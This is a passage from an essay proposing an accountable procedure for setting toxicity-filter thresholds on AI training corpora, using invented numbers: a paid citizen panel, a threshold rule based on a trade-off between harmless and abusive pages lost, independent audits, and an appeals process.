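The Common Pile, an example of good current practice, publishes the settings for its toxicity filter. Kandpal and colleagues list a threshold of 0.1 for 12 of 29 sources, including court decisions, and none for the others. They applied the filter to one collection of pre-1929 books but not to Project Gutenberg, many of whose books are just as old. Their only explanation is that the sources are diverse and so have separate thresholds. A historian who noticed that a book was missing could see which setting might have removed it, but would have no formal way to challenge that setting.

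A fuller procedure might work as follows, with invented numbers. A developer wants to remove abusive pages from a million web documents. A classifier gives each document a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which documents are removed. Before training, it publishes a proposal that includes the filter's purpose, the classifier, three possible thresholds and a provisional filter record. An independent body draws a panel by lot, with extra places for groups whose writing such filters often remove, and pays the panel's members.

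The auditor, not the developer, draws 500 documents at random from each range of scores. Several panel members read each one, without seeing its score, and say whether it is abusive. They will disagree on some, so the panel fixes a rule in advance (here, a majority decides) and publishes how often it was split. Scaled up to the whole corpus, the results look like this:

| Toxicity score | Documents | Abusive | Harmless | Harmless per abusive document |
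|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 17,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 | 3.25 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 45,000 | 2,000 | 43,000 | 21.5 |

The panel can now answer a question that needs no technical knowledge: how many harmless pages would you give up to be rid of one more abusive one? Call the answer λ. The developer should lower the threshold as long as

harmless documents lost ÷ abusive documents removed < λ

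for the next range of scores. If the panel says 5, the threshold is 0.3. At 0.1, the filter would remove another 2,000 abusive pages and 43,000 harmless ones. A developer that wanted 0.1 anyway could still choose it, but would have to explain in writing why an abusive page is worth more than 21 harmless ones.

Averages can hide heavy losses in one subject or group of authors, so the panel also looks at who wrote the harmless pages and what they are about. Suppose a tenth of the harmless pages scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 concern pregnancy or sexual health, subjects that make up 1% of the corpus. The panel could recommend a second check for such pages before the filter deletes them. The developer publishes its decision and reasons, commits to a list of document fingerprints before and after the filter, and trains the model. The auditor later runs the filter on a sample to confirm that the developer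 used the threshold it announced.

The clinic then types its address into a public form and learns that the toxicity filter removed its breastfeeding page, which scored 0.34. It appeals. A reviewer who doesn't work for the developer reads the page within 30 days and finds it harmless. Adding the page to an already trained model would be expensive, if it's possible at all, so the developer includes it in the next corpus instead. If appeals about one kind of page keep succeeding, the developer has to test the filter again on that kind. If the developer refuses, or if the auditor finds that it actually used 0.1 as its cutoff, the case goes to the regulator, which can fine the developer. The developer can challenge the fine in court.

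Spammers would appeal too, so the reviewers would need to limit appeals, for example to one per site for each version of the corpus. If five people each read 1,500 documents at two minutes a document, the panel would need 250 hours, and paying for that time would be a trivial expense next to a training run. A developer makes hundreds of such choices and couldn't take them all to a panel. It could reserve the procedure for the few filters that remove the most text or affect groups most unevenly, and publish its reasons for the rest.
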